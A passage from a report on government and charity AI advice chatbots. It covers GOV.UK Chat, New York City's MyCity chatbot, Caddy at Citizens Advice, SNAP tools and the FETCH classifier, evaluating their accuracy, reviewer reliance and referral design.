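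GDS measures accuracy with a mixture of subject experts and automated tools, and its definition is fairly strict. An answer counts as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published GOV.UK content, and inaccurate answers often deal with only part of the question. This makes it hard to compare the tool with Canada's, which reached 95% accuracy in its second trial and 96.7% in its third. In the second trial, evaluators judged only 80.5% of answers to be fully correct and useful. Around 14% were not wrong but fell short of that standard, and GDS might have marked many of them as inaccurate.

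If GDS's two percentages apply to the same questions, then out of every 100 questions within scope, about 79 get an accurate answer, 9 get an inaccurate one and 12 get none. The 12 people without an answer at least know that they still need one. For the other 9, everything depends on what was wrong. Leaving out a phone number is a small matter, while telling someone they can't claim a benefit is a serious one, and GDS doesn't say how many errors were of each kind. (A service needs its own criteria and live monitoring for this, as GDS has.)

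User ratings are a poor substitute for measuring accuracy. In a survey of app users, 73% found the tool useful and 64% were satisfied with it. GDS lists only 45 survey responses for the app pilot, so the margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way. The prototype's ratings were almost the same, at nearly 70% and just under 65%. Accuracy seems to have improved a lot without visibly changing users' opinions of the tool. One likely reason is that users rate the tool before they find out whether the answer was right. Another may be that ratings also depend on speed, since satisfaction rose when GDS simulated faster answers.

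Some participants said the tool had saved them a call to a department. Canada asked users about this directly in its first trial, and 22% of those who gave feedback said they no longer needed to call or visit an office. This is encouraging, but people who give feedback aren't typical users, and nobody checked whether they phoned later. According to DSIT's record, GOV.UK Chat was faster and easier than browsing the website but only about as fast and easy as using its search box, so it may save little time for people who already search well.

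### The launch and its first figures

The Government Digital Service (GDS) made the tool available to all app users on 26 March 2026 without publicity, and launched it officially on 14 May. In the seven weeks between, more than 7,800 people asked over 15,000 questions, most often about tax, driving and transport, and benefits, according to GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). GDS says the tool performed as well as it had in the pilot.

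That is about 300 questions a day, compared with around 100,000 calls a day to the government's helplines, so the tool couldn't have made a noticeable difference to the phone lines by May. Only about 1.4% of the app's registered users had tried it, but GDS hadn't yet promoted it, so this is weak evidence of how popular it will become. GDS planned to start testing it on the GOV.UK website later in 2026, which would reach many more people, though most visitors may still ignore it. When Canada advertised its tool on employment insurance pages, about 0.5% of visitors clicked through, compared with 2% on the contact page, where people are presumably about to phone or write.

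Other governments are following. Singapore began testing a similar chatbot in August 2026, and CNA's *Singapore government beta testing new chatbot to make official information more accessible* (2026) reports that officials don't intend it to replace helplines or staff. The US government launched America.gov on 29 September. Oberoi's *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (2026) reports that it draws on more than 29,000 official sources and lets people upload PDFs. For now it only provides information, but applications and renewals are planned from 2027.

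### A general rule without its exception

The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which provides tax guidance for people who can't afford an adviser, tested GOV.UK Chat in May 2026 by asking it a series of common tax questions. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) describes three of the questions in detail.

The first question was whether someone who had received £5,000 in bank interest needed to do a tax return. The tool correctly said that people must register if their savings income is over £10,000, and that £5,000 is below this. It added that other factors could still make a return necessary and explained how HMRC collects tax without one. LITRG considered this a comprehensive and useful response.

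The second question was whether someone would owe capital gains tax if they gave a house to their sister. The tool's answer was no. But the law generally treats a gift as if the owner had sold the asset at market value, so the bill could be large, for example on a rental property that has risen in value. Someone who receives no money for a house might assume that there is no gain to tax, and the tool's answer would confirm that mistake.

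The third question was whether someone with a £33,000 pension has to repay their winter fuel payment. The tool's answer began with no. That is right if the pension is their only taxable income, because people have to repay the payment only if their total taxable income is above £35,000. Someone who also has more than £2,000 of other taxable income, such as rent or a second pension, does have to repay it. The answer then suggested checking total income against the threshold, but a reader who stopped after the first sentence would have missed this.

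The pension answer is an error of omission, meaning it states a general rule but leaves out, or gives too late, the exception or threshold that decides the person's case. Clarifying questions may not prevent such errors, because GDS introduced them for ambiguous questions. The pension question is clear but lacks a fact, and the person asking has no way of knowing that the fact matters. The Open Data Institute found the same problem in one of the general-purpose models it tested, which gave a small charity a tax deadline without asking about its legal form, which determines both the return and the deadline.

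A tool that detects the gap can prompt the user with "Do you have any income besides your pension?" before answering. It can also put the condition in the first sentence: "Not if your total taxable income is £35,000 or less." The second method is less personal but works even if the user never replies. The tool did something similar with the bank interest question, where it gave the threshold and added that other factors could matter.

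To do either reliably, the tool needs a list of the facts each rule depends on. Staff could write short lists for the rules people ask about most. The list for winter fuel payments would include total taxable income as well as age and country. The tool would then compare the list with what the person has said and ask about whatever is missing. Writing these lists is a lot of work for 100,000 pages but quite feasible for a charity that deals mostly with evictions and a few benefits.

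Errors of omission also affect some people more than others. A general rule fits most people, so a tool that gives only that rule can score well on average while failing most of the people covered by an exception. Many of those people are clients of frontline services. Someone with a small pension, a part-time job and a lodger probably needs an advice charity more than someone whose only income is one pension. A tool that is 90% accurate for the general public could therefore be much less accurate for a charity's clients.

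LITRG's tests suggested that accuracy on tax questions is lower than GDS's figure of 90%. The sample was small and LITRG doesn't give a score, so the tests are better evidence of what kinds of error occur than of how often. LITRG advises users to read the whole answer, follow the links and take screenshots, and reminds them that taxpayers remain responsible for getting their tax right. This raises a question of liability, which matters more when the government itself gives the wrong answer.

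### New York City's chatbot

New York City launched a chatbot for business owners in October 2023 as part of MyCity, an overhaul of its digital services. It ran on Microsoft's AI service and was supposed to answer from more than 2,000 city web pages. In March 2024 the news organisations The Markup and THE CITY published tests in which the chatbot told people to break the law.

The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) reports that the chatbot said employers could take a share of their workers' tips, businesses could refuse cash, and landlords could discriminate against tenants who pay with housing vouchers. The first two are illegal in New York, and the third is illegal except in rare circumstances. The chatbot also failed to give the correct minimum wage.

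Brooklyn Eagle's *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024) reports that Mayor Eric Adams conceded the chatbot's answers were "wrong in some areas", but kept it online and said the city would fix it. The city relabelled it as a beta product and told users not to treat its responses as legal or professional advice. When reporters then asked the chatbot whether they could use it for professional business advice, it said yes.

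The chatbot probably gave that reply because the warning was on the web page around it and nobody had given the warning's text to the model. Canada's AI Answers had the same gap. After people asked 462 questions about the tool itself in one trial, the team published a page about the tool and gave the tool access to it.

The reporting doesn't establish which step caused the other errors. The collection of pages for businesses may have said little about housing vouchers, in which case the tool should have declined to answer. The answers were also inconsistent. A tenants' lawyer asked whether New Yorkers could withhold rent if their landlord didn't make repairs, and the chatbot said no. Reporters then asked it the same question twice, word for word, and got two drastically different replies. The Markup suspected that the city was changing the tool at the time. If it wasn't, the variation suggests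 that the model wasn't keeping to a source. A service can easily check for such variation by asking the same question ten times.

The city later improved some answers and seemed to restrict what the chatbot would respond to, but the chatbot stayed online for another 22 months. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and said that ending it could save around half a million dollars. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that building its foundations alone had cost nearly $600,000, and that the city had taken it down by 4 February. The city posted a notice on the chatbot's page that the beta test had ended and directed visitors to its main website.

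City agencies still use AI for other things, such as matching a photo that a resident uploads to the 311 app with the right service request, according to City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026). The chatbot's main lesson seems to be about when to launch. Adams's chief adviser compared the chatbot to the early days of MapQuest, an online map service that improved as people used it. A driver soon notices a wrong map, but an employer who keeps workers' tips on official advice may not learn of the mistake until someone complains, and the workers lose money in the meantime.

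### Tools that start from the person's situation

People who contact a frontline service usually want to know what to do about their own problem. KFF Health News describes a former Social Security employee who phoned the agency on his son's behalf to ask how to avoid overpayments that the government might later reclaim. An AI chatbot answered and repeated canned answers to generic questions until it malfunctioned and transferred him to a person.

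LIA does somewhat better than this. It can interpret a message such as "I got go cort what i do", and for a tenant facing eviction it explains what to do, how to appeal and which documents to collect. Since November 2025 people have also been able to speak to it, which should help those who find typing or reading difficult. However, Legal Aid of North Carolina tells users that LIA can't answer specific questions about their case. It uses what they say to choose the right general information, and the tenant still has to work out how it applies to them.

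Usage is substantial, though the charity's figures are hard to reconcile. The project overview, last updated in June 2025, lists over 15,000 conversations since the July 2024 launch. A later announcement, Legal Aid of North Carolina (2025), reports that LIA supported more than 50,000 in its first year. The two figures probably measure different things.

Keith Porcaro, a law professor at Duke University, and his students audited LIA's first six months, and the charity used their recommendations to improve the tool. In Duke Law's *Making AI Legal Self-Help Tools More Useful* (2026), he points out that people tell jumbled, emotional and incomplete stories, which can lead a chatbot to give wrong or irrelevant information. He argues that users shouldn't be solely responsible for catching these mistakes before they file something in court and lose their rights.

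His class later audited a chatbot that the Nevada courts offer to people without lawyers in family cases, rating its answers in 1,462 user sessions on a five-point scale. About 46% were helpful and actionable, meaning they were correct and included a next step. Another 1%, or about 15 sessions, were harmful, and the remaining 53% or so fell in between. A service would worry most about the harmful answers, but those in between also affect the queue, because someone who gets a harmless answer with no clear next step will probably phone.

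Propel's trials respond more closely to a person's circumstances. More than 5 million people a month use the company's app to check their SNAP balance, and about 200,000 of them have a deposit that doesn't arrive as expected. Usually the cause is paperwork. Guarino explains in *Using AI to help SNAP recipients diagnose and restore lost benefits* that people who panic and reapply may make things worse, because a new application restarts a 30-day processing period. Often they only need to submit a late report, sign a form or send in a payslip.

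Propel built an algorithm that detects a missed deposit and alerts the user, so the tool has this information before the user types anything. The company then tested two kinds of help. In California, about 1,300 people used a form that asked questions to identify the likely cause and then pointed them to the right action. California suited this test because recipients there can submit a periodic report online a month late and still get their benefits back. Propel used AI to write the form's code, but the questions followed a fixed decision tree that staff had edited, so no language model produced the answers people saw.

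The second test, in spring 2025, was of a chat assistant for recipients nationwide that combined a language model with a detailed written guide. About 1,000 people, 53% of those eligible, used it. The assistant adapted its instructions to the person's state, and it recognised "smrf" as Hawaii's abbreviation for its six-month report form. When one user switched to Haitian Creole, it did too, although nobody had planned for this. If the assistant detected that it couldn't help, a member of Propel's staff contacted the user directly.

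Both tests had a randomised control group, which is rare for tools of this kind. In both, people offered help got their next deposit sooner and were more likely to have their benefits restored in the same month. These results are better evidence than accuracy scores or ratings because they measure whether people got their food benefits. However, Guarino describes the improvements only as "modest but meaningful" and gives no figures. He also suggests that such tools can reduce calls to state agencies but reports no data on calls.

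Propel's test included human backup. Staff could follow up on each case the assistant couldn't handle because there were only about 1,000 users. That would be much harder with 200,000 missed deposits a month. Models have improved since then but still make many mistakes on this kind of task. As of 12 October 2026, the best model on Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026), which tests how well AI can help people navigate SNAP, had 77% accuracy.

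Guarino doesn't compare the two tools, so there is no evidence that the chat assistant worked better than the form. A service whose callers mostly have the same few problems should probably try a form first. Staff can check every path through it before anyone uses it, and when a rule changes they know which question to edit. A chat assistant makes more sense when people's problems vary too much for a decision tree or are hard to describe by choosing from a list.

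## Giving the tool to advisers instead of the public

Propel's chat assistant passed a case to staff only when it couldn't help. A service can instead put a trained adviser between the tool and every client. The adviser asks the tool the client's question, judges the answer and decides what to pass on. The adviser can also find out that the client has a second pension or lives with their landlord. People who aren't online or who struggle with reading can benefit without using the tool themselves. But every answer still takes an adviser's time, so the tool doesn't help people who can't reach one.

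The safety of giving the tool to advisers depends on how well they notice when it is wrong. In the best experiment so far, caseworkers gave much better answers with a chatbot's help but were bad at noticing its mistakes.

### Caddy and the supervisor's check

When a trainee at Citizens Advice gets a difficult question, they usually message a supervisor, who works out the legal issue and suggests what to do. Stanford Law School's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice* describes how this system became a bottleneck as demand rose, because there were too few experienced supervisors. The local Citizens Advice charity for Stockport, Oldham, Rochdale and Trafford built an AI tool called Caddy to speed up the process. According to SCVO's *Building Caddy* (2025), the first prototype took about four weeks. A more robust version took another year or so, at roughly two days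 a week, with help from the UK government's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI).

An adviser using Caddy types a question into the office's existing chat program. Caddy searches GOV.UK and Citizens Advice's own guidance, and a language model drafts an answer with links. A supervisor can comment on the draft, then approves or rejects it. According to i.AI's user guide *Introducing Caddy*, the adviser sees the draft only if the supervisor approves it, and otherwise sees the supervisor's comments. The adviser then explains the answer to the client in their own words.

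At a meeting of Scottish charities in 2025, someone asked whether the supervisor was an unnecessary step and whether the money would be better spent on training. Stuart Pearson, who presented Caddy for the charity, replied that the supervisor's check was a crucial safeguard against AI errors. The check also has a regulatory purpose, because advisers need accreditation to give immigration advice in the UK. The charity holds that Caddy itself gives no advice, since an accredited supervisor validates each answer.

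### What the Caddy trial found

The charity tested Caddy in six offices for four to six weeks. UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant* reports results from over 1,000 calls in which advisers used it. Supervisors passed on 80% of the drafts without revising them, usually within four minutes. Advisers who had Caddy were more than twice as likely as those in a control group to say they were confident in their advice, and one and a half times as likely to say they could resolve the client's problem.

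i.AI calls this a randomised controlled trial, but it doesn't seem to have published the number of advisers, how it assigned them or the percentages behind the ratios. Its publications page, *Insights*, lists full evaluations of two of its other tools but only a blog post on Caddy. "Twice as likely" could mean a rise from 10% to 20% or from 45% to 90%. A thousand calls is a good number, but if thirty advisers took them, the result on confidence depends on the opinions of thirty people.

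The trial would also have understated Caddy's effect if advisers in the control group used it. In *i.AI's approach to evaluation* (2025), the unit's evaluation lead describes people in control groups borrowing colleagues' laptops to use the tool being tested. Randomising whole teams is one remedy, but with six offices it could leave as few as three in each group.

The published figures for time saved differ. Stanford Law School reports that response times fell from 10 minutes to 4, a 60% drop that it describes as 50%. i.AI says in *Building better frontline services* that Caddy halved the time taken to respond to questions. More Radio, carrying a Sky News story, reports that the average length of a phone call fell from 8 minutes to 4.

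The claim about phone calls is much bigger than the others. If calls took half as long, the same staff could handle about twice as many. But if only one call in five involves a question that the adviser would put to a supervisor, saving six minutes on each of those questions would shorten the average call by 1.2 minutes.

Supervisors may save less time than the response times suggest. Suppose a supervisor used to spend ten minutes on each question and now spends three minutes checking Caddy's draft. If advisers ask three times as many questions because Caddy is convenient, the supervisor's workload falls by only a tenth.

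The 80% figure is the share of drafts that supervisors approved, which may differ from the share that were correct. A supervisor can send back a correct draft because it is unclear, or approve one that contains a mistake. Stanford Law School attributes the failures partly to vague questions from advisers and partly to Caddy's two sources, which didn't always cover specialised benefit and debt cases in enough detail. The charity planned to add sources and have Caddy ask follow-up questions.

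Some advisers didn't want to wait for a supervisor in low-risk cases, so the charity looked at letting experienced advisers approve answers themselves. Supervisor checks appear to have loosened since then. In an earlier case study, *Caddy*, i.AI and the charity wrote that advisers and supervisors always reviewed the tool's output. In 2026, i.AI described Caddy as routing answers for human checks "when needed", without explaining what triggers a check. More than 40 offices now use Caddy and over 70 more are waiting for it. A supervisor had approved every draft that advisers in the trial saw, so if many answers now reach advisers without that approval, the trial can't show how safe those answers are.

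### An experiment with right and wrong suggestions

Without a supervisor, clients depend on the adviser to judge the tool well. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested that judgement in 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles, who help people apply for benefits but don't decide who gets them. They had four years' experience on average. Such caseworkers may deal with a dozen or more programmes, which makes it hard to become expert in any one.

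Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's version of SNAP. The researchers based the questions on mistakes that auditors often find in real SNAP cases, and two experts confirmed each answer. A card next to each question described the client. One question was whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. The answer was yes for a client over 60 who received Social Security, but would have been no for a younger client without a disability.

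The researchers randomly assigned 31 caseworkers to see only the questions. The other 94 also saw a chatbot's suggestion for each one. The researchers had collected these suggestions from OpenAI models in advance. With the experts' help, they had chosen the most helpful correct answer to each question and, where they had one, the most plausible wrong answer. They could then decide how many wrong suggestions each caseworker saw, from none to 21 out of 45, which made the chatbot between 100% and 53% accurate. With this design, the results don't go out of date when models improve.

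| Accuracy of the suggestions | Caseworkers | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 31 | 49% |
| 53–73% | 26 | 57.1% |
| 80–93% | 17 | 73.2% |
| 96–100% | 51 | 76.3% |

Baseline accuracy was low, at 49%, because the questions were meant to be difficult. Guessing would get 20 to 25% right. The best suggestions raised accuracy by 27 percentage points, which is a very large gain for people who already do this work.

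But caseworkers left many correct suggestions unused. In the group whose suggestions were at least 96% accurate, anyone who followed them all would have scored at least 96%, but the average was 76.3%. That was only three points higher than in the group whose suggestions were 80 to 93% accurate. Gosciak and colleagues call this levelling-off the "AI underreliance plateau", and it begins when the chatbot is about 80% accurate. Even when every suggestion was correct, caseworkers got only 65% of the hard questions right.

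Caseworkers also followed wrong suggestions, in many cases on questions they would otherwise have got right. On the 35 questions for which the researchers had wrong suggestions, caseworkers without a chatbot were right 38% of the time, while those who saw a wrong suggestion were right only 18.5% of the time.

Caseworkers both over-relied and under-relied on the chatbot because they couldn't tell good suggestions from bad ones. Their estimates of its accuracy had almost no correlation with its actual accuracy (0.04). They reported following about 70% of its suggestions, and their agreement did not differ significantly between good and bad chatbots. Years of experience made little difference to their scores. Persuading these caseworkers to trust the chatbot more would lead them to use more of its correct answers, but also more of its wrong ones.

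The suggestions saved no time. Participants took a median of 37 seconds per question with them and 38 without. But the researchers had asked them not to look anything up, so the control group answered from memory. An adviser who would otherwise spend ten minutes searching a manual or waiting for a supervisor could still save time, as advisers in the Caddy trial apparently did.

The better chatbots would have scored higher alone, but the results don't justify removing the caseworker for real clients. The experiment gave everyone the client's relevant details on a card, while in a real interview somebody first has to ask for them. The multiple-choice format also makes the test easier for the chatbot. A chatbot for caseworkers from Nava, a company that builds digital services for government, got 85% of the multiple-choice questions right but only 76% when it had to answer the same questions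 in its own words.

### How often a suggestion must be right

A suggestion can do more good when the caseworker probably doesn't know the answer, and more harm when they do. The published results by difficulty make it possible to estimate how accurate a chatbot must be before it helps at all. Let n be the caseworkers' accuracy with no suggestion, c their accuracy with a correct suggestion and w their accuracy with a wrong one. If the chatbot is right with probability p, their expected accuracy is

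p × c + (1 − p) × w.

This is higher than n only if p is greater than (n − w) / (c − w). For easy questions, that is (75 − 29.7) / (85.4 − 29.7), or about 81%.

| Questions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75% | 85.4% | 29.7% | 81% |
| Medium (11) | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% | 56% |
| Hard (20) | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% | 17% |

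A chatbot that is right 75% of the time on every kind of question would raise accuracy on the hard questions by about 32 percentage points but lower it on the easy ones by 3 or 4.

The break-even figures are calculated from Gosciak and colleagues' results and don't appear in their paper. They are based on only 35 questions, all selected because a language model had got them wrong at least once. Only four of the questions are easy, so the 81% is very rough. Weighting the three rows by their number of questions gives averages of about 38%, 73% and 18%, close to the published ones, so the inputs are consistent. The average loss from a wrong suggestion is 18 points in the paper's text, but its chart implies 19.5. The difference hardly changes the result. The formula assumes that a wrong suggestion does the same damage whether the chatbot is usually right or usually wrong. That seems reasonable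 here, because caseworkers followed good and bad chatbots about equally often.

The 17% for hard questions is less reassuring than it looks. Caseworkers without suggestions got 22.4% of these right, about what they would have got by guessing. An adviser with a real client can look up the rule, ask a supervisor or call the client back instead of guessing. Suppose these checks would give the right answer 60% of the time, and that advisers skip them when the chatbot offers an answer. The chatbot would then have to be right about 86% of the time to be worth using.

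Still, a service could reasonably tell advisers to use the tool for unfamiliar questions but not routine ones. It should also find out how accurate the tool is on routine questions, because a wrong suggestion does the most damage there and nobody expects it.

### Making the check work

Telling advisers to be careful is unlikely to be enough. Gosciak and colleagues note that earlier research found little evidence that warnings about a tool's limitations work, and that such warnings can also make people distrust correct answers. A confidence score next to each answer may not improve accuracy if people and models tend to make the same mistakes. The researchers are more hopeful about quoting the relevant policy word for word so that caseworkers can verify the answer. They are now studying whether this improves accuracy. Quotations would help only caseworkers who read them, and 37% of participants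 in the researchers' experiment failed an attention check. The researchers kept these participants in the main results because caseworkers in real offices are often distracted too.

Their most cautious suggestion is that caseworkers perhaps shouldn't use a chatbot for the most consequential questions, such as whether someone is eligible, and should find and check the rule themselves. This would give up some of the tool's benefit, since eligibility questions are often the hard ones.

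Macleod and Austin, in *Seeing the System*, studied how Caddy fits into the work of the charity that built it, where Austin works. They argue that a human check is meaningful only if the reviewer can see the sources and their dates, understands the system's limits, has the authority to reject an answer and leaves a record of what they saw and did. Otherwise the reviewer takes the blame for mistakes they had no practical way to catch. In Nava's pilot, caseworkers asked for a visible "last updated" date on every answer because they were afraid of giving clients outdated rules.

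A service could test whether reviewers catch mistakes by occasionally putting a draft with a known error into the review queue, and intercepting it if the reviewer approves it. Approval rates don't measure this. If reviewers approved three of twenty such drafts, and one in ten ordinary drafts contained a serious error, about 15 of every 1,000 answers would reach clients with a serious error. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many errors advisers make without the tool, which few services know.

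### Whether advisers keep using it

Caseworkers in the experiment saw a suggestion with every question whether they wanted one or not, but in an office they have to remember that the tool exists and decide it is worth opening.

Nava put its chatbot into Benefit Navigator, a web tool that caseworkers in Los Angeles County use to help clients with benefits and tax credits. The chatbot answers from sources that Nava selected and links to them. *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers* (Chen, Esposito and colleagues) reports on a 14-week pilot with 61 caseworkers at six organisations. About 65% of those with access used the chatbot, sending an average of 14 prompts each, or roughly one a week. Use declined over time.

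Opinions of the chatbot were mixed. The pilot measured satisfaction with the Net Promoter Score, which is the percentage of users who would enthusiastically recommend a product minus the percentage who are unenthusiastic or negative. The chatbot scored 11, and 40% of respondents were enthusiastic, so about 29% must have been unenthusiastic or negative.

Nava PBC's *Learning how caseworkers use our AI-powered chatbot* (2025) gives some reasons for the low use. Some caseworkers checked benefits only once or twice a month and forgot about the tool. Others felt they already knew the answer, or preferred official websites. The chatbot covered state and federal programmes but couldn't list nearby shelters or hotlines, which clients often need that day. Caseworkers who liked it said it was quick enough to use with the client in the room, and they trusted it more than a web search because it showed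 its sources.

Staff used the tool more at organisations that process new clients quickly than at those that work with the same clients for a long time. They also used it more where managers kept reminding them about it and colleagues helped one another. An overloaded helpline resembles the first kind of organisation, so its staff might use the tool more than average, although its managers may have less time for training and reminders.

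Nava also wanted to know whether the chatbot made the rules easier for advisers to learn and the job less stressful. The results suggested that it did, but they were not statistically significant because the sample was small and too few people answered the final survey. The reading level of the chatbot's answers does support keeping an adviser between the chatbot and the client. The answers were at a 10th- to 12th-grade level, above the recommended 8th grade, so many clients would have needed someone to explain them.

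Chen and colleagues also estimate that the chatbot improves caseworkers' accuracy by 40% on average, but this figure comes from the experiment with hypothetical questions, not from the 14 weeks of real cases. In the experiment, average accuracy rose from 49% without suggestions to 70.4% with them, a relative gain of a little over 40%. More than half of the caseworkers who saw suggestions were shown ones that were at least 96% accurate, whereas Nava's own chatbot would have scored between 76% and 82% on the same sets of questions. The pilot didn't measure whether real clients got more accurate answers.

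### Other services that began with staff

Lone Star Legal Aid, which serves part of Texas, is building three chatbots and released the first two to its own staff in spring 2026. Juris helps the organisation's lawyers with legal research, and LSLAsks answers employees' questions about internal matters such as HR and IT (Ayala, 2026, *From Pilot to Practice*). The third, NAVI, will help members of the public identify their legal problem and find nearby services. It was still in preparation in September.

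This order makes sense. A mistake by LSLAsks about the holiday policy doesn't put a client's home at risk, and a lawyer who uses Juris can check the case it cites. Staff can report errors through the tools while the organisation learns how to run them. NAVI also needs material from several other organisations and has to match people to services by county. Lone Star plans to run its AI on its own computers instead of relying only on cloud services, partly for privacy and to avoid paying for each use. Its example is evidence about the order in which to introduce tools, but it hasn't published figures on accuracy or time saved. Legal Aid of North Carolina, by contrast, already offers LIA to the public.

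England's Department for Education tried an AI assistant for a central team of policy experts who answer questions from regional officers. The digital agency dxw ran the three-month experiment with the department and describes it in *Experimenting with generative AI to support delivery officers at DfE*. The assistant was most useful when the answer was in a large amount of guidance on one subject and would have taken a person a while to find. It saved no time on questions that staff could answer from memory. It couldn't answer questions that depended on local circumstances, but it could find the relevant national rule for an expert who knew the local situation. The restriction to one subject is awkward for an advice charity, whose clients often have debt, housing and benefit problems at the same time.

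France had a more ambitious plan, closer to Caddy's. France Services is a network of local offices where advisers help people deal with government agencies. The state's digital directorate, DINUM, announced that it would give Albert, its own generative AI tool, to volunteer advisers in these offices. DINUM's report for 2024 lists a version called Albert MFS among the AI products it had developed. DINUM doesn't seem to have published what happened when the advisers used Albert, so it isn't clear whether the project succeeded. A newer assistant, which DINUM tested with 10,000 licences between December 2025 and June 2026, is for civil servants in general. DITP's *Expérimentation de l’Assistant IA dans la fonction publique* (2026) sets out the evaluation of that tool, but its results wouldn't show how well Albert worked in France Services offices.

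A simpler French tool drafts replies to people who leave feedback about a public service, and staff can change or delete the draft before sending it. According to DITP (2025), the government's modernisation directorate, the average reply time fell from 19 days to 3, and 68% of users found the replies useful. DINUM reported a fall from 7 days to 3 when it announced Albert, for what appears to be the same tool at an earlier stage. The starting points are very different, so the size of the improvement depends heavily on which offices and months the government chose for comparison. Without a control group, it is also unclear how much of the fall was due to the AI and how much to managers paying attention to slow replies.

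Three French government inspectorates, IGF, IGAS and IGA (2026), concluded that AI tools made for a particular job are more promising than general assistants, provided the agency builds them with the staff who will use them. Nava's experience fits this, since caseworkers could have told its designers early on that they needed local shelters and hotlines.

### Choosing between a staff tool and a public one

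A staff tool is the better choice when the answer depends on facts that the client won't think to mention and when a mistake could leave them without a home or income. It also needs advisers who spend a lot of time looking things up or waiting for a supervisor. If they already know most of the answers, the tool will save little time, and its occasional wrong suggestions may do more harm than its correct ones do good. A service whose advisers spend their time writing notes should probably start with a note-taking tool instead, which doesn't have to answer questions about the law. i.AI reports that in early results, Justice Transcribe, a tool for probation officers, cut note-taking time by 50%.

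A public tool is better for questions with the same answer for nearly everyone, such as which form to use or where to send it. Only a public tool can also reach people who don't get through to an adviser. AdviceUK's *Trusted Advice When It Matters* (2026) reports that 31% of people who sought free, independent advice couldn't get it, were still waiting or had waited over a month for help with at least one problem. In the same poll, 35% of UK adults had used an AI tool such as ChatGPT for advice or information on problems like debt, benefits or housing. So for many people whom a service turns away, the realistic alternative to its public tool is a general-purpose chatbot, not an adviser. A tool that uses official guidance, as GOV.UK Chat does, helps these people if it is better than that chatbot, but it could still do harm if people who would have reached an adviser use it instead.

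It is less clear whether a public tool should handle serious problems. The Centre for Homelessness Impact is running a randomised trial of a chatbot that gives people personalised housing advice before they reach a crisis and drafts letters to landlords and councils. The trial will measure whether fewer people later need the help that councils must by law give people who are homeless or about to be. If the chatbot works, the case for limiting public tools to simple questions will be much weaker. In AdviceUK's survey, 81% of adults agreed that AI cannot replace a human adviser for complex or sensitive problems, so they would presumably still need convincing.

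Many services will eventually want both kinds of tool, but it makes sense to build the one for staff first. Advisers' questions show what clients need to know, and supervisors' corrections show where the tool goes wrong. The service can then limit the public tool to topics where supervisors almost never correct a draft. Citizens Advice has considered something similar for Caddy, with a bank of vetted answers that could go out without review and might later support a chatbot for clients.

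Reusing approved answers in a public tool is risky because a supervisor approves each one for a particular client. If an adviser has already established that the client is a tenant in a self-contained home, the approved answer may not mention lodgers, and it would be wrong for someone who asks the same question but shares a kitchen with their landlord. Each answer in the bank would need to include the facts the adviser had checked, and the public tool would have to ask about those facts before using the answer.

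## Identifying the problem and referring the person to the right service

A tool has to establish that someone has a housing problem before moving on to detailed questions, such as whether they share a kitchen with their landlord. Steenhuis uses the message "I am getting kicked out" to show how hard this can be. The sender could be a tenant with an eviction notice, a woman whose boyfriend wants her out of his flat, a student facing expulsion or someone who has broken the rules of a shelter. Each needs a different service, and not all of them need a lawyer.

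To refer someone, the tool has to classify the problem, ask for missing facts, check whether the person is eligible for help, and find a service that is open to them. These steps overlap, since the tool may need an answer before it can classify the problem. A mistake at any step can send the person to the wrong place. If each of the four steps went right 90% of the time and the errors were independent, about 66% of people would reach the right service. Most published results cover only one or two steps, so a high score is weak evidence of how many people reach the right service.

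### Classifying the problem

The FETCH classifier sorts requests using the Oregon State Bar's two-level list of 244 categories. The list groups specific categories under 15 broad areas of law, such as "Real Property" and "Criminal Law".

FETCH sends the person's description and the category names to three cheap language models (GPT-5-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Small). Each model can return one or more categories, a request for more information, or a note that the person hasn't described a legal problem. FETCH also gets categories from two older methods. One looks for keywords, and the other, Spot, is a conventional machine-learning classifier from Suffolk University Law School.

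The system then takes a weighted vote, giving more weight to methods that have been more accurate. Suppose, with invented weights, that each language model's vote counts 9, Spot's counts 6 and the keyword search's counts 5. For "I am getting kicked out", two of the three models might return a landlord-tenant label, for 18 points. The third model and Spot might return domestic violence, for 15, and the keyword search might return something else, for 5. The person would see the top two labels, so someone whose boyfriend is throwing her out could still find the right one.

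Voting helps because the methods make different mistakes. Steenhuis tested FETCH on 419 real requests to the Oregon State Bar. The three language models scored about 87% to 88% individually, while FETCH's full combination of methods scored 97.37%. GPT-5, a much more capable model, scored 96.66% by itself. The difference is three requests, which is too few to show that FETCH is more accurate than GPT-5.

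FETCH is cheaper than GPT-5, but the savings are too small to matter much. At the prices Steenhuis used, GPT-5 would cost about $327 a year for Oregon's 100,000 inquiries, and FETCH's three small models about $103. A service with one good programmer and little time could reasonably use a single strong model and skip the voting.

The 97.37% also means less than it seems to, because answers that were right only about the broad area appear to count as full successes. An answer was supposed to get full credit if one of its two labels matched the one that bar staff had chosen, and half credit if a label was only in the right broad area. But the half points don't seem to have lowered the percentage. A score of 97.37% is 408 out of 419, which leaves the 11 errors that Steenhuis examined. Two of those were duplicates, and in all nine that the paper describes, both labels were in the wrong broad area.

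Staff had also labelled about 300 of the 419 requests only by broad area, so those requests can't be used to test whether FETCH finds the specific category. At most 119 can be used for that, and Steenhuis doesn't report a separate score for them. If the person who is getting kicked out is a tenant, any label under "Real Property" would have counted as correct. That area also includes disputes with neighbours and building contractors, and a lawyer who handles roofing contracts may not take evictions.

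On the other hand, Steenhuis attributes four of the 11 errors to bar staff, who had, for example, filed a request for help with a small-claims case under criminal law. Only two were clear errors by the language models. This suggests that FETCH may be about as accurate as the staff it would relieve, but nobody has measured how accurate the staff are. Steenhuis also re-examined only the failures, so if FETCH matched any other wrong labels from staff, those matches would count as successes.

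### Asking for missing facts

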